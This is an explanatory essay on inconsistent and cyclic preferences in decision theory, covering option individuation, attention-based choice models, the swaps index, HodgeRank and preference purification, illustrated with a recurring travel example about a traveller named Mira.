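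In Broome's example, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. He says that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have visited Rome. He therefore counts these as two different ways of staying at home, which gives him four options and no cycle. Broome argues that if people may always draw such distinctions, transitivity rules out no pattern of choice. The moderate Humean view, that reason requires only consistent preferences, then becomes the extreme view that reason does not constrain preferences at all.

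To prevent this, he proposes that two options count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also considers a variant that allows any distinction but requires people to be indifferent between two options if nothing about them justifies a preference.

Under both versions, Mira's inconsistency remains if being able to go to the beach gives her no good reason to value the city differently. If we refuse to distinguish C₁ from C₂, her original cycle returns. If we distinguish them but require her to be indifferent between them, the ordering that removed the cycle is no longer allowed, because it ranks C₁ above the Alps, the Alps above the beach, and the beach above C₂, and therefore C₁ above C₂.

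Broome's principle requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide which differences make a preference rational. Suppose two of Mira's friends watch her make all four choices. One thinks it is reasonable to enjoy the city less when she has given up the beach for it, so he considers her consistent. The other thinks that the trips she turns down should not affect how she values the trip she takes, so he considers her inconsistent. Their only disagreement is about what is worth caring about, not about what she did. A moderate Humean cannot settle it by siding with the second friend, because that would mean calling a single preference, the one for C₁ over C₂, irrational.

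### Asking what the person cares about

Humeans can reply that a distinction only has to matter to the person, whether or not it should. The philosopher James Dreier would ask Maurice whether, when he stays at home, he cares what else was on offer. If he does, his preferences are rational. They are irrational if he had not noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but did not care about the difference. Transitivity then still rules out some preferences, and nobody has to judge whether the fear of looking like a coward is a good reason.

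Another Humean reply is that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything the person cares about. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, explicitly required this of his descriptions. The axioms then restrict her preferences among the options as she sees them. How she sees them is a separate question about her psychology.

Both replies replace the judgement of value with a fact about the person, but her choices may not reveal that fact either. We could leave Mira's city as one option and divide the Alps instead, into the Alps when the beach is available (A₁) and the Alps when it is not (A₂). Perhaps she enjoys the mountains more when she has turned down a beach for them. Both redescriptions fit everything she does:

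| Menu | Her choice | If the city is two options | If the Alps are two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | Alps | A above B | A₁ above B |
| {B, C} | beach | B above C₂ | B above C |
| {A, C} | city | C₁ above A | C above A₂ |
| {A, B, C} | Alps | A above B and C₂ | A₁ above B and C |
| Full ordering | | C₁, A, B, C₂ | A₁, B, C, A₂ |

The two orderings predict the same choice from every menu, but they imply opposite advice for a friend who wants to please her. If the city is counted as two options, she is happiest in the city with no beach available, so the friend should take the beach off the menu. If the Alps are counted as two options instead, she is happiest in the Alps with the beach available, so the friend should leave it on.

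We could ask her, and her answer would be useful evidence. But Tversky's participants were almost certain that their preferences were transitive, and if people construct preferences when asked about them, they may construct the reasons too.

### Preferences over properties

Dietrich and List formally model how people see their options. Each option on a menu has a set of properties. Some belong to the option itself, such as being a big apple, and some belong to the menu, such as including something with chocolate. Others depend on both, such as not being the last apple in the basket. In the model, a person pays attention to certain properties on each menu and has a ranking of combinations of properties. She chooses the option whose combination ranks highest.

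One of their characters, Polite Pauline, avoids taking the last fruit of any kind and otherwise wants the biggest fruit she can get. Offered two small apples and a big banana, she takes an apple, because she ranks small and polite above big and impolite. If we remove one apple, both remaining fruits are the last of their kind, so she takes the banana. A single ranking of combinations of size and politeness explains both choices, though no ranking of the fruits alone does.

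The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool in decision analysis, already ranks combinations of properties. Dietrich and List add properties that depend on the menu, and let a person's attention change from one menu to another. They also treat the apple as the same option on every menu, since an observer can see an apple but has to infer what Pauline notices about it.

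Dietrich and List's model would be as empty as the menu labels if it allowed a separate property for every combination of option and menu. They reject this as bad methodology, and compare choosing the list of properties to choosing the explanatory variables in a statistical analysis. They also allow a person's attention to differ between two menus only if the menus differ in some property on the list.

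*Where do preferences come from?* (2013) shows that even modest restrictions can make the approach testable. Suppose someone never pays attention to more than three properties at once, and every option either has or lacks each property. At any one time, she can distinguish at most 2³ = 8 classes of option, and she must be indifferent between options in the same class.

Properties also let an observer predict choices in new situations. Suppose that, under a rule similar to Rubinstein and Salant's, Mira dislikes taking any trip that another trip on the menu beats on both price and weather, as the beach beats the city. The city has this defect whenever the beach is available, which gives the ordering C₁, A, B, C₂ again. Now suppose the travel agent raises the beach's price above the city's. The city no longer has the defect, so Mira should choose it from all three trips, as long as the new price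 makes no other difference to her. An observer who had only attached a menu to each option would have no basis for this prediction.

The model can also explain lapses in manners. Another character, Weak-willed William, makes the same polite choices as Pauline until a chocolate-covered fruit is available. The smell then makes him forget his manners and take the biggest fruit. He still ranks the combinations as Pauline does, but he has stopped paying attention to politeness. Dietrich and List suggest that framing effects often come from shifts in attention, while caring about the menu itself is often a sign of sophisticated reasoning.

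To say that William chose badly, we need a standard for what he should have noticed. Dietrich and List can add standards for which properties a person should attend to and how they may weigh them, but these are separate from the explanation of what the person does. We still need Broome's judgement of value to call William irrational, but not to predict that he will take the biggest fruit.

### Does all behaviour maximise some utility function?

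Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes the same argument about agents in general. He was responding to the claim that results like von Neumann and Morgenstern's show that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. A policy is a rule for what an agent does after every possible history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. For any policy, we can define a utility function

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes act a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

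Over ten steps, an agent that follows the policy scores 10, and an agent that departs from it once scores at most 9. This holds even if the world responds at random, because the score for each act doesn't depend on what happens next. If departing from the policy could make the run last longer, we can add a rule that the agent scores nothing after its first departure. Any agent with a policy therefore maximises expected utility, even one that only twitches on the ground.

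The trick depends on letting utility apply to whole histories. Suppose instead that utility depends only on Mira's final trip and how much money she has left, and that more money is always better. In a scheme known as a money pump, a trader charges her a small fee for each swap around her cycle until she is back to her original trip. No utility function of this kind can explain why she paid to end up with the trip she started with.

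But we can't simply ban preferences over histories. Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home also ends up where she started with less money. The airline has not exploited her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris.

Grace accepts that an outsider can find a utility function for any behaviour, but denies that this makes the agent coherent because, in her view, coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs the agent actually has. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will let the other have their way. Neither car moves, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

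She also imagines a software assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership no better than the original $5 one. An outsider could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it actually wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this and change its preferences, it has a reason to do so.

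Grace argues that even if coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, it can make some behaviour more likely, because agents with conflicting preferences have a reason to change. She does not know how strong this pressure to change is, and notes that it has not made humans coherent. Her argument also may not apply to an agent that only tends to behave in certain ways and has nothing like preferences inside it.

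Grace's reply works only if preferences are more than patterns in behaviour. If they are states of mind, a redescription of Mira's options is correct only if it matches a distinction she draws. New choices can be evidence that she draws it, as long as the observer commits to the distinction before seeing them. For example, if Sen's dinner guest refuses the last apple out of politeness, she should be willing to take the only apple when alone at home.

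## Can inconsistent choices be corrected to the nearest ordering?

A finer description makes Mira's choices consistent by changing what counts as an option. We could instead keep her three trips as the options, assume that some of her choices were mistakes, and look for the ordering that contradicts the fewest of her choices.

Her choices from pairs were the Alps over the beach, the beach over the city, and the city over the Alps. They form a cycle, so every ordering contradicts at least one of them. Three orderings contradict exactly one:

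- A-B-C, from best to worst, reverses her choice of the city over the Alps.
- B-C-A reverses her choice of the Alps over the beach.
- C-A-B reverses her choice of the beach over the city.

Each trip comes first in one of these orderings, second in another and last in the third. We can therefore conclude that she made at least one mistake, but we can't tell which trip she likes best.

### Counting swaps

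Her choice from the full menu can break the tie. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose a score that works for menus of any size. For each choice, they count how many options on the menu a candidate ordering ranks above the one the person took. To make the ordering fit the choice, we would have to swap each of these options with the chosen one. The score of an ordering P is the total over all her choices:

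score(P) = Σ n(M, a) × (number of options in M that P ranks above a),

where n(M, a) is how many times she chose a from the menu M. The nearest ordering is the one with the lowest score. Dividing that score by the number of choices gives the swaps index, which measures how inconsistent she is.

Mira's choice of the Alps from the full menu adds nothing to the score of A-B-C, which ranks the Alps first. It adds 1 to the score of C-A-B, which ranks one other trip above the Alps, and 2 to the score of B-C-A, which ranks both other trips above the Alps.

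| Ordering | Choices from pairs reversed | Score on all four menus | Score if she meets {A, C} three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B-C-A | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C-A-B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A-C-B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B-A-C | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C-B-A | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Across all four menus, A-B-C wins with the lowest score, 1. But suppose the beach hotel is often full, so Mira chooses between the Alps and the city three times and picks the city each time. A-B-C now scores 3, and C-A-B wins with 2. Mira still makes the same choice from every menu, but the top-ranked trip changes from the Alps to the city because of how often the hotel was full.

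If she had faced that menu exactly twice, the two orderings would have tied. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that ties are rare when menus can occur with any frequency, because two orderings tie only if their weighted counts are equal.

The Houtman–Maks index also selects the best-fitting ordering, but it counts every contradicted choice equally, however bad the choice was. In the example with the full hotel, C-A-B and B-C-A tie because each contradicts two of her choices. The swaps score favours C-A-B because B-C-A implies that she took the worst trip on the full menu.

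In practice, the two measures usually agree. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed an experiment by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 chose bundles of two goods from 11 menus. Seventy were consistent. Among the other 58, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.97, compared with 0.51 between the swaps index and Afriat's index, which uses prices to measure mistakes. But the two measures ranked some participants differently: one needed only two choices removed, but those two required five swaps, while another needed three choices removed but only three swaps.

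Apesteguia and Ballester describe their index as a measure of lost welfare, but it measures that loss by counting places on a ranking. For Mira's friend, the index counts taking the city instead of the beach and taking the beach instead of the Alps as one swap each, though the first loses more than twice as much utility. Apesteguia and Ballester offer weighted versions for analysts who know more about the options, but someone must supply the weights.

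The nearest ordering can also contradict every choice a person made when a particular pair was available. Suppose someone makes 100 choices among x, y and z. She takes x from {x, y} 49 times and y from {y, z} 49 times. She also takes y once from all three and z once from {x, z}. The nearest ordering is x-y-z, with a score of 2, which ranks x above z even though she never took x when z was available. That is sensible if she has an ordering and made two mistakes, because x above y and y above z imply x above z. But unless we already believe her preferences are transitive, we have no evidence that she likes x more than z.

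### Splitting preferences into scores and cycles

To turn a cycle into an ordering, we have to break it somewhere, even if we have no reason to choose one point over another. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents HodgeRank, a method that separates the part of the data that fits a ranking from the part that forms cycles. Jiang and colleagues designed it to combine many people's ratings, such as viewers' scores for films, but it also works for one person's comparisons.

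We start with a margin m(x, y) for each pair, which is positive if the person prefers x to y and negative if she prefers y to x. HodgeRank then gives each option a score s that makes the differences between scores match the margins as closely as possible. It does this by minimising

Σ (s(x) − s(y) − m(x, y))²

over all the pairs she has compared. The scores give a ranking, and whatever they fail to explain is a cyclic remainder.

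If we know only which trip Mira picked from each pair, every margin is 1 in the direction of her choice. Each trip beats one other and loses to one other, so HodgeRank gives all three the same score and leaves the entire cycle in the remainder. Minimum correction, by contrast, gave three conflicting orderings for the same data.

The result is more informative when we know how strong her preferences are. Suppose she would pay $40 to swap the beach for the Alps, $40 to swap the city for the beach and $10 to swap the Alps for the city. The best scores are 10 for the Alps, 0 for the beach and −10 for the city:

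| Swap | What she would pay | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| beach for Alps | $40 | 10 | 30 |
| city for beach | $40 | 10 | 30 |
| Alps for city | $10 | −20 | 30 |

The remainder is a pure cycle, so it is the same for every swap. Jiang and colleagues call the sum of the margins around a triangle its curl. Here the curl is 40 + 40 + 10 = 90, so a trader could charge Mira $90 for taking her once around the cycle. The scores don't affect the curl because their differences cancel out around the triangle. Jiang and colleagues show that the same calculation can detect arbitrage between currencies, using the logarithms of exchange rates as the margins.

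The size of the remainder indicates how far to trust the ranking, and Jiang and colleagues call it a "certificate of reliability". In this example, the squared payments add up to 3,300, with 600 explained by the scores and 2,700 left in the remainder. HodgeRank ranks the Alps first, but its scores explain only 18% of the variation in what she would pay.

With yes-or-no choices, even a perfect ordering leaves a remainder, because every win counts as a margin of 1. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, A would have to beat C by 2 for the scores to fit exactly, but it beats C by only 1. The curl therefore has size 1 when three options are in order and size 3 when they form a cycle.

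Jiang and colleagues also distinguish local from global inconsistency. Suppose a group of gourmets can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or on how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. These inconsistencies are local, so we can trust the ranking of the groups but not the order within each group. Global inconsistency can arise when some comparisons are missing. If people compare six options only with their neighbours in a ring, their choices can form a cycle of six even though no three options have all been compared with one another. HodgeRank assigns cycles like this to a separate global part of the remainder.

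The margins can also be proportions of choices or log-odds. The Bradley–Terry model, which AI developers fit to human comparisons, uses log-odds.

### Preferences as directions of movement

Michael Aird, who wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis and drew on ideas from Justin Shovelain, applies the same mathematics to preferences over quantities that vary continuously. He represents a person's situation as a point on a map, with wealth on one axis and security on the other. An arrow at each point shows which way the person would like to move and how strongly. Together, the arrows form a vector field.

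Aird gives the example of a woman named Alice who prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. He plots the cars by weight and sportiness, with arrows pointing in the direction she prefers. If her preferences were consistent, the arrows would all point uphill on a single landscape whose height is her utility. Instead, they run in a loop. Alice could keep moving in the direction she prefers and arrive back at the same car, so no landscape can assign that car a single height. Curl measures how much the arrows circulate around a point.

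Aird proposes removing the curl with Helmholtz's theorem, which splits a suitably smooth field into a part without curl and a part that only circulates. We would keep the curl-free part and read Alice's utility from it. Aird had not implemented this. Alice compared only four cars, so we would have to guess the arrows everywhere else on the map, which HodgeRank does not require. Aird notes that many different fields would fit her four answers.

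A reply to Aird's post disputes that the curl should be removed. Someone may reasonably want to move in a circle through states of the world, as Grace's traveller does when she flies to Paris and back. The reply accepts that a circular preference is inconsistent if the options are whole histories. A correction therefore depends on first describing the options properly. Removing the curl from the preferences of someone who enjoys the journey would delete part of what she wants.

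### What exact correction costs

*Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, represents preferences as a graph, with an arrow from x to y if the person prefers x to y. To correct the graph, we add and remove as few arrows as possible until it represents a strict ordering. Reversing an arrow counts as two changes, because we remove one arrow and add another. However, the graph cannot represent preferences that depend on which other options are available, such as preferring a to b when they are the only options but b to a when c is also available.

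In a longer follow-up, niplav proves that finding the nearest ordering is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses Slater's problem, the NP-hard problem of finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest results in a tournament where everyone plays everyone else. Any fast method for correcting preferences would also solve Slater's problem quickly. With three trips we can check all six orderings, but ten options have about 3.6 million orderings and twenty have more than two quintillion.

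Minimising swaps is just as hard, since it is the same problem when a person chooses once from each pair. Apesteguia and Ballester point out that it is a form of the linear ordering problem, which has exact algorithms and fast approximations. HodgeRank is much easier to compute, because the work grows only with the cube of the number of options.

An exact correction may also have many equally good answers. If the person has expressed no preferences, every ordering of n options requires the same number of new arrows, so all n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) are equally near. There are this many ties because preferences are missing. A cycle of three options, where preferences conflict, has only three nearest orderings. Still, unique answers became rarer as graphs grew in niplav's counts for every graph with up to five options. The counts imply that 28% of graphs with three options have a single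 nearest ordering, compared with 16% for four and 10% for five.

Minimum correction can change parts of a person's preferences that are already consistent, which we might hope to preserve. If her preferences among fruits are in order, and so are her preferences among dairy products, it would be odd if sorting out her preferences over food in general changed either of them. Yet even a preference between just two options can be reversed. Suppose she prefers d to c, c to both a and b, and both a and b to d, and has no preference between a and b. Her preference for d over c is part of two cycles, one through a and one through b. Reversing it breaks both, so the nearest orderings are c-a-b-d and c-b-a-d, which put c first and d last even though she preferred d to c.

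HodgeRank can also overturn consistent parts, and in niplav's tests it preserved them less often on average. A method could return several orderings so that each consistent part survives in at least one, but niplav proves that the list can grow exponentially. Suppose there are n separate three-way cycles, stacked so that the person prefers everything in a higher cycle to everything in a lower one. A largest possible consistent part contains one arrow from each cycle, so there are 3ⁿ such parts. One ordering can agree with at most two of the three arrows in each cycle, so it preserves at most 2ⁿ of the parts. Preserving them all takes at least 1.5ⁿ orderings, or at least 58 for ten cycles and over 600 million for fifty.

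But if a person prefers every option in one group to every option in another, niplav proves that every nearest ordering keeps the first group on top. If an ordering put an option from the lower group above one from the upper group, we could move the upper one back above it and get closer to the original preferences. niplav checked every graph with up to five options and random graphs with up to 13, and conjectures that HodgeRank also keeps the first group on top. So if Mira prefers all three of her trips to staying at home, we can correct her cycle in any of the three ways and staying at home will still rank below every trip.

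### Why gambles are harder

People can also be inconsistent about gambles, even if they rank the outcomes consistently. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices are between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. They differ only in the other 89% of cases, where both options give $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, this difference should not affect which option people prefer.

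A graph of the outcomes can't represent this kind of conflict, even if we attach a strength to every arrow. Suppose someone chooses between lotteries that each give him a trip to either the Alps or the beach. He prefers a 75% chance of the Alps to a 25% chance, which implies that he likes the Alps more than the beach. But he also prefers a 30% chance of the Alps to a 70% chance, which implies the opposite. Whichever way we draw the arrow between the two trips, it contradicts one of these preferences.

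If we treat every gamble as an option in its own right, even two outcomes give infinitely many options, one for each probability. niplav found no practical way to store arbitrary preferences over these options and no method for correcting those preferences.

The problem is manageable if there are only finitely many gambles. Apesteguia and Ballester count swaps as before, but consider only orderings that some expected utility function could produce. In their example, independence requires that x ranks above y if and only if z ranks above w. Suppose a person takes x from {x, y} four times, y from {x, y, w} three times and w from {z, w} three times. Without independence, the nearest ordering is x-y-w-z, with a score of 3. But this ranks x above y and w above z, which independence forbids. The nearest permitted ordering is y-x-w-z, with a score of 4, so the person's choices between z and w have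 reversed the ranking of x and y.

If we apply this correction to someone who made each of the Allais choices once, we get another tie, because reversing either choice would make the pair satisfy independence. The correction therefore gives us no reason to think that she is really cautious rather than really bold.

### When closeness is evidence

The nearest ordering may be useful even if it isn't evidence of a hidden preference. A person who wants to become more consistent might want to give up as few of their choices as possible. niplav (2023) takes roughly this view, and uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for convenience rather than as the true ideal of rationality. If this is the aim, Mira can settle the three-way tie herself, perhaps by deciding which of her choices she most wants to keep.

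To find out what she already prefers, we need a reason to think that she chooses correctly more often than she makes mistakes. Apesteguia and Ballester formalize this by assuming that she has a true ordering and that, for any two options, she takes the better one more often than the worse one, counting all the menus that contain both. They prove that her true ordering then has the lowest score, and that no other ordering ties with it if every menu appears in the data.

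Any ordering other than her true one ranks some pair of neighbouring options the wrong way round. Switching them affects the score only through menus that contain both and from which she chose one of the two. She chose the better one more often, so the score falls. We can repeat such switches, lowering the score each time, until we reach her true ordering.

Several familiar mistakes satisfy the condition. A shopper's valuation of each option may fluctuate at random, she may usually pick the best option but sometimes overlook it, or she may choose less carefully when little is at stake. Lu and Netzer extend the result to shoppers with infinitely many possible bundles, under a similar condition that only some models of imperfect choice satisfy. The theorem assumes that the condition holds in the observed choices, but with only four choices, one slip can violate it.

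The condition fails when people don't notice good options. Suppose Mira likes the city best, but the travel agent lists it on the last page of the brochure and she sees it only a quarter of the time, so she takes the Alps over the city in three choices out of four. Collecting more data would only make us more confident in the wrong ordering. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest giving different weights to different pairs in such cases, but we would need to know what she tends to overlook to choose the weights.

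How we should count repeated choices also depends on whether her mistakes are independent. Suppose her true ordering is A-B-C and she makes a mistake in one choice out of ten. If the mistakes are independent, she would pick the city over the Alps three times in a row only once in a thousand, so three such choices are strong evidence against A-B-C. But if she makes the same mistake whenever she faces that menu, we learn no more from seeing it three times than from seeing it once. We should then count each menu once, which makes A-B-C the nearest ordering again.

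Apesteguia and Ballester recommend caution when the swaps index is high, since even the nearest ordering then fits badly. But a low index doesn't prove that the choices contradicting the ordering were mistakes. Jiang and colleagues warn that cycles may be a real feature of the data rather than noise, for example when someone judges the options by several criteria. If Mira is following Rubinstein and Salant's rule about price and weather, she made all four choices as she intended. In that case, A-B-C misrepresents her choice between the Alps and the city, though it fits her other choices.

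## Is there a consistent preference beneath the mistakes?

We can infer what a person prefers from the ordering nearest to her choices only if we know something about how she makes mistakes. Many economists assume that people have consistent preferences, which they would act on if they reasoned properly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to recover these preferences from imperfect choices "preference purification".

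Sometimes the preference beneath a mistake is easy to identify. Energy companies often sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to choose the cheapest. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize purification in general but accept that we can reasonably call these choices mistakes. Customers presumably want to pay less for the same thing, and the ranking of tariffs by price doesn't depend on their opinions.

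Most of the inconsistencies that psychologists study involve options with no objective ranking. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various amounts of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or some money, but the median value of the mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. A likely explanation is that people feel losses more strongly than gains, but this doesn't show whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

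### The case for purified preferences

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use purified preferences to justify "nudges", which steer people towards better choices without removing any options. In their best-known example, the director of a cafeteria knows that customers take more of whatever food she displays prominently. She can't simply give them what they would choose anyway, because that depends on how she arranges the counter. Thaler and Sunstein want her to choose the arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues take this to mean judged by the preferences customers would reveal with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

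Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker turn purification into a calculation. They consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but his answers conflict. They propose fitting a model in which people misjudge probabilities and give extra weight to losses. The doctor then removes both distortions, keeps the patient's utilities and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility. With enough data, the same method could determine which choice to reverse in the Allais paradox, where reversing either one makes a person consistent. But this assumes that expected utility theory is the right standard and that the person's way of weighing probabilities is an error.

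Hausman defends purification by defining what a preference is. In his view, someone prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after thinking about everything she takes to bear on how much she values them. Preferences are therefore more like judgements than feelings, and can be mistaken. They should also be transitive, because if x is better than y all things considered, and y is better than z, then x must be better than z. He thinks someone's preferences are usually good evidence of what would make her well off, unless something like inattention, overconfidence or addiction has distorted them, but he doesn't think that satisfying them is what makes her well off.

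This explains why a person's preferences ought to be consistent, but we would need a separate reason to believe that she has consistent preferences underneath her mistakes.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that no one has explained why people would have consistent preferences beneath their mistakes. In their view, economists who purify preferences picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists have studied the shell in detail, but nobody has described how the agent inside it reasons.

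"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes an imaginary man, SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every piece of published information. He is otherwise just like Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to take cream cake when it is at the front of the counter. Thaler and Sunstein need SuperReasoner to be equally likely to take the cake wherever it is, because otherwise the cafeteria director has no fixed standard to aim at. But SuperReasoner could know everything about the cake and still want it more when it is in front of him. Better reasoning doesn't obviously help with the mug either, since no fact about mugs shows that one is worth $3 rather than $7.

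One could reply that purified preferences are consistent because they track something consistent, such as a person's objective well-being. Infante and colleagues answer that economists could then measure well-being directly, without asking what people would choose if they reasoned perfectly. The appeal of purification is that it respects people's own judgements. If so, something in their minds has to make those judgements consistent. But evidence that arbitrary numbers can shift what people will pay suggests that their minds often contain nothing that does this.

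Thoma (2020) describes orthodox welfare economics as humble about other people's interests, because economists rely on people's own choices instead of an expert's opinion of what is good for them. When no single preference ordering fits those choices, someone has to decide which ones to disregard, so it is unclear how economists can remain anti-paternalist.

Hausman is more cautious than many of the economists he defends and has serious reservations about nudges as a policy. Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticize in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), their reply to his comment on their paper.

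A later reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to keep purification without assuming an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purified preferences can be her actual preferences, corrected to meet a standard of coherence, so they need not come from a flawless reasoner inside her.

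This avoids the doubtful psychology, but we cannot work out what Mira wants from a standard of coherence alone. All six orderings of her three trips are coherent, so we still need to know how her choices went wrong.

Infante and colleagues' critique is strongest against the assumption that everybody has purified preferences about everything. It is weaker when an economist identifies a particular mistake and works out what it implies, as with the energy tariffs. Overlooking an option is another mistake of this kind.

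### Inferring preferences from what people overlook

If a person overlooks an option, as Mira might overlook a trip on the last page of the brochure, choosing another option doesn't show that she likes it more. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) assume that a person has a preference ordering and always picks the best option she notices. We write Γ(M) for the options she notices on the menu M.

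If Γ could be anything, her choices would reveal nothing, because she might never have noticed any option except the one she took. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore add one condition:

if x is not in Γ(M), then Γ(M without x) = Γ(M).

In other words, removing an option she had overlooked doesn't change what she notices. This is plausible if she doesn't know she is missing anything. It also holds if she considers only the three cheapest suppliers, or if she decides which options to investigate by weighing the likely benefit against the effort. It can fail when the menu carries information, as it does for the diner who takes frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen.

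Mira chose the Alps (A) from the full menu, but when we removed the beach (B), she chose the city (C). If she had overlooked the beach on the full menu, removing it would not have changed what she noticed, and she would have chosen the Alps again. So she did notice the beach and chose the Alps over it, which means she prefers the Alps to the beach.

The same reasoning works for any menu. If a person chooses x, and removing y makes her choose something else, she prefers x to y. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that these comparisons, together with any that follow from them by transitivity, are all that her choices reveal. Mira reveals only one, because removing the city from the full menu doesn't change her choice. That leaves three orderings, each with its own account of what she overlooked:

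- A-B-C, if she overlooked the Alps when the only alternative was the city.
- A-C-B, if she overlooked the Alps in that choice and also overlooked the city when the alternative was the beach.
- C-A-B, if she overlooked the city whenever the beach was available.

The third would be true if the travel agent never mentioned the city while he still had beach trips to sell. So her favourite could be the Alps or the city, but not the beach. Unlike the nearest ordering, this conclusion doesn't depend on how often she faces each menu, as long as she keeps making the same choices.

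The model also draws only limited conclusions from decoys. Suppose someone takes $6 over a Cross pen, but takes the Cross pen when a worse pen is also on offer. Removing the worse pen changes her choice, so she prefers the Cross pen to the worse one, but her choices don't show whether she prefers it to the money.

With three options, no set of choices can refute the model. Any comparison it reveals ranks the option chosen from the full menu above one of the others. These comparisons can't form a cycle, so all 24 possible choice functions fit the model. With four or more options, the revealed comparisons can form a cycle, and if they do, the model is false.

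Oddly, an economist who uses this model can learn about a person's preferences only from her inconsistencies. If her choices satisfy the ordinary consistency condition, removing an option she didn't choose never changes her choice, so she reveals no preferences. She might be following an ordering, or she might notice only the option she takes.

Those inconsistencies can overturn conclusions that seem safe. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a supermarket customer who visits only the first aisle, which has room for two products. She likes t best, then x, then z, then y. The boxes of x and y are too big to share an aisle, and the shop always puts y and z in the first aisle when it has them. It adds t only if there is space left after placing everything else.

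| In stock | First aisle | She buys | What the change reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z | |
| x, z, t | x, z | x | removing y changed her choice, so z is above y |
| x, t | x, t | t | removing z changed her choice, so x is above z |

Transitivity correctly implies that she prefers x to y. But she never buys x when y is in stock, so the unambiguous choice relation wrongly ranks y above x.

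### A different model gives a different preference

Economists have proposed other conditions on attention. Lleras, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay start from the idea that options are harder to notice on crowded menus, so they assume that a person who notices an option on a large menu also notices it on any smaller menu that contains it.

Under this assumption, Mira's choices reveal a different preference. She chose the Alps from the full menu, so she must have noticed them there, and therefore also when her only options were the Alps and the city. She chose the city from that pair, so she prefers it to the Alps and must have overlooked it on the full menu. This leaves the orderings B-C-A, C-B-A and C-A-B, and rules out A-B-C, the ordering nearest to her choices.

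If both conditions on attention hold, the only possible ordering is C-A-B, meaning she prefers the city to the Alps and the Alps to the beach. Both conditions hold in the case of the travel agent who keeps quiet about the city.

In Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti's "rational shortlist method", a person first eliminates every option that another option on the menu beats on one criterion, then chooses from the remaining options by a second criterion. Rubinstein and Salant's rule, which begins by crossing out trips that are worse than another trip on both price and weather, works this way.

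Mira's choices reveal part of each criterion. She chose the Alps from the full menu, so no trip beats the Alps on the first criterion. She chose the city over the Alps, so the Alps don't beat the city on that criterion either. The second criterion must therefore rank the city above the Alps. Since she still chose the Alps from the full menu, the city can't have been on that shortlist. Only the beach could have eliminated it, so the beach beats the city on the first criterion. If both criteria are transitive, the first compares only the beach and the city, and the second ranks the city first, the Alps second and the beach third.

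| Assumption about Mira | What her choices reveal | Orderings that remain |
|---|---|---|
| She usually chooses the better option of any two | nothing for certain, but one ordering fits best | A-B-C |
| Removing an overlooked trip doesn't change what she notices | A above B | A-B-C, A-C-B, C-A-B |
| Trips she notices on a large menu, she also notices on a smaller one | C above A | B-C-A, C-B-A, C-A-B |
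| Both conditions on attention hold | C above A, A above B | C-A-B |
| She shortlists by one transitive criterion, then chooses by another | B beats C on the first, C beats A on the second | C-A-B on the second criterion |

In the last row, it isn't clear that Mira has made a mistake. As Masatlioglu and colleagues point out, someone who shortlists has considered every option and eliminated some on purpose. If Mira's first step is a shortcut to save time, we might say that she really prefers the city and the shortcut sometimes hides it from her. But if she cares about price and weather for their own sake, both criteria express what she wants, and neither is her true preference. Her choices would be the same in both cases.

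### How many explanations fit the same choices

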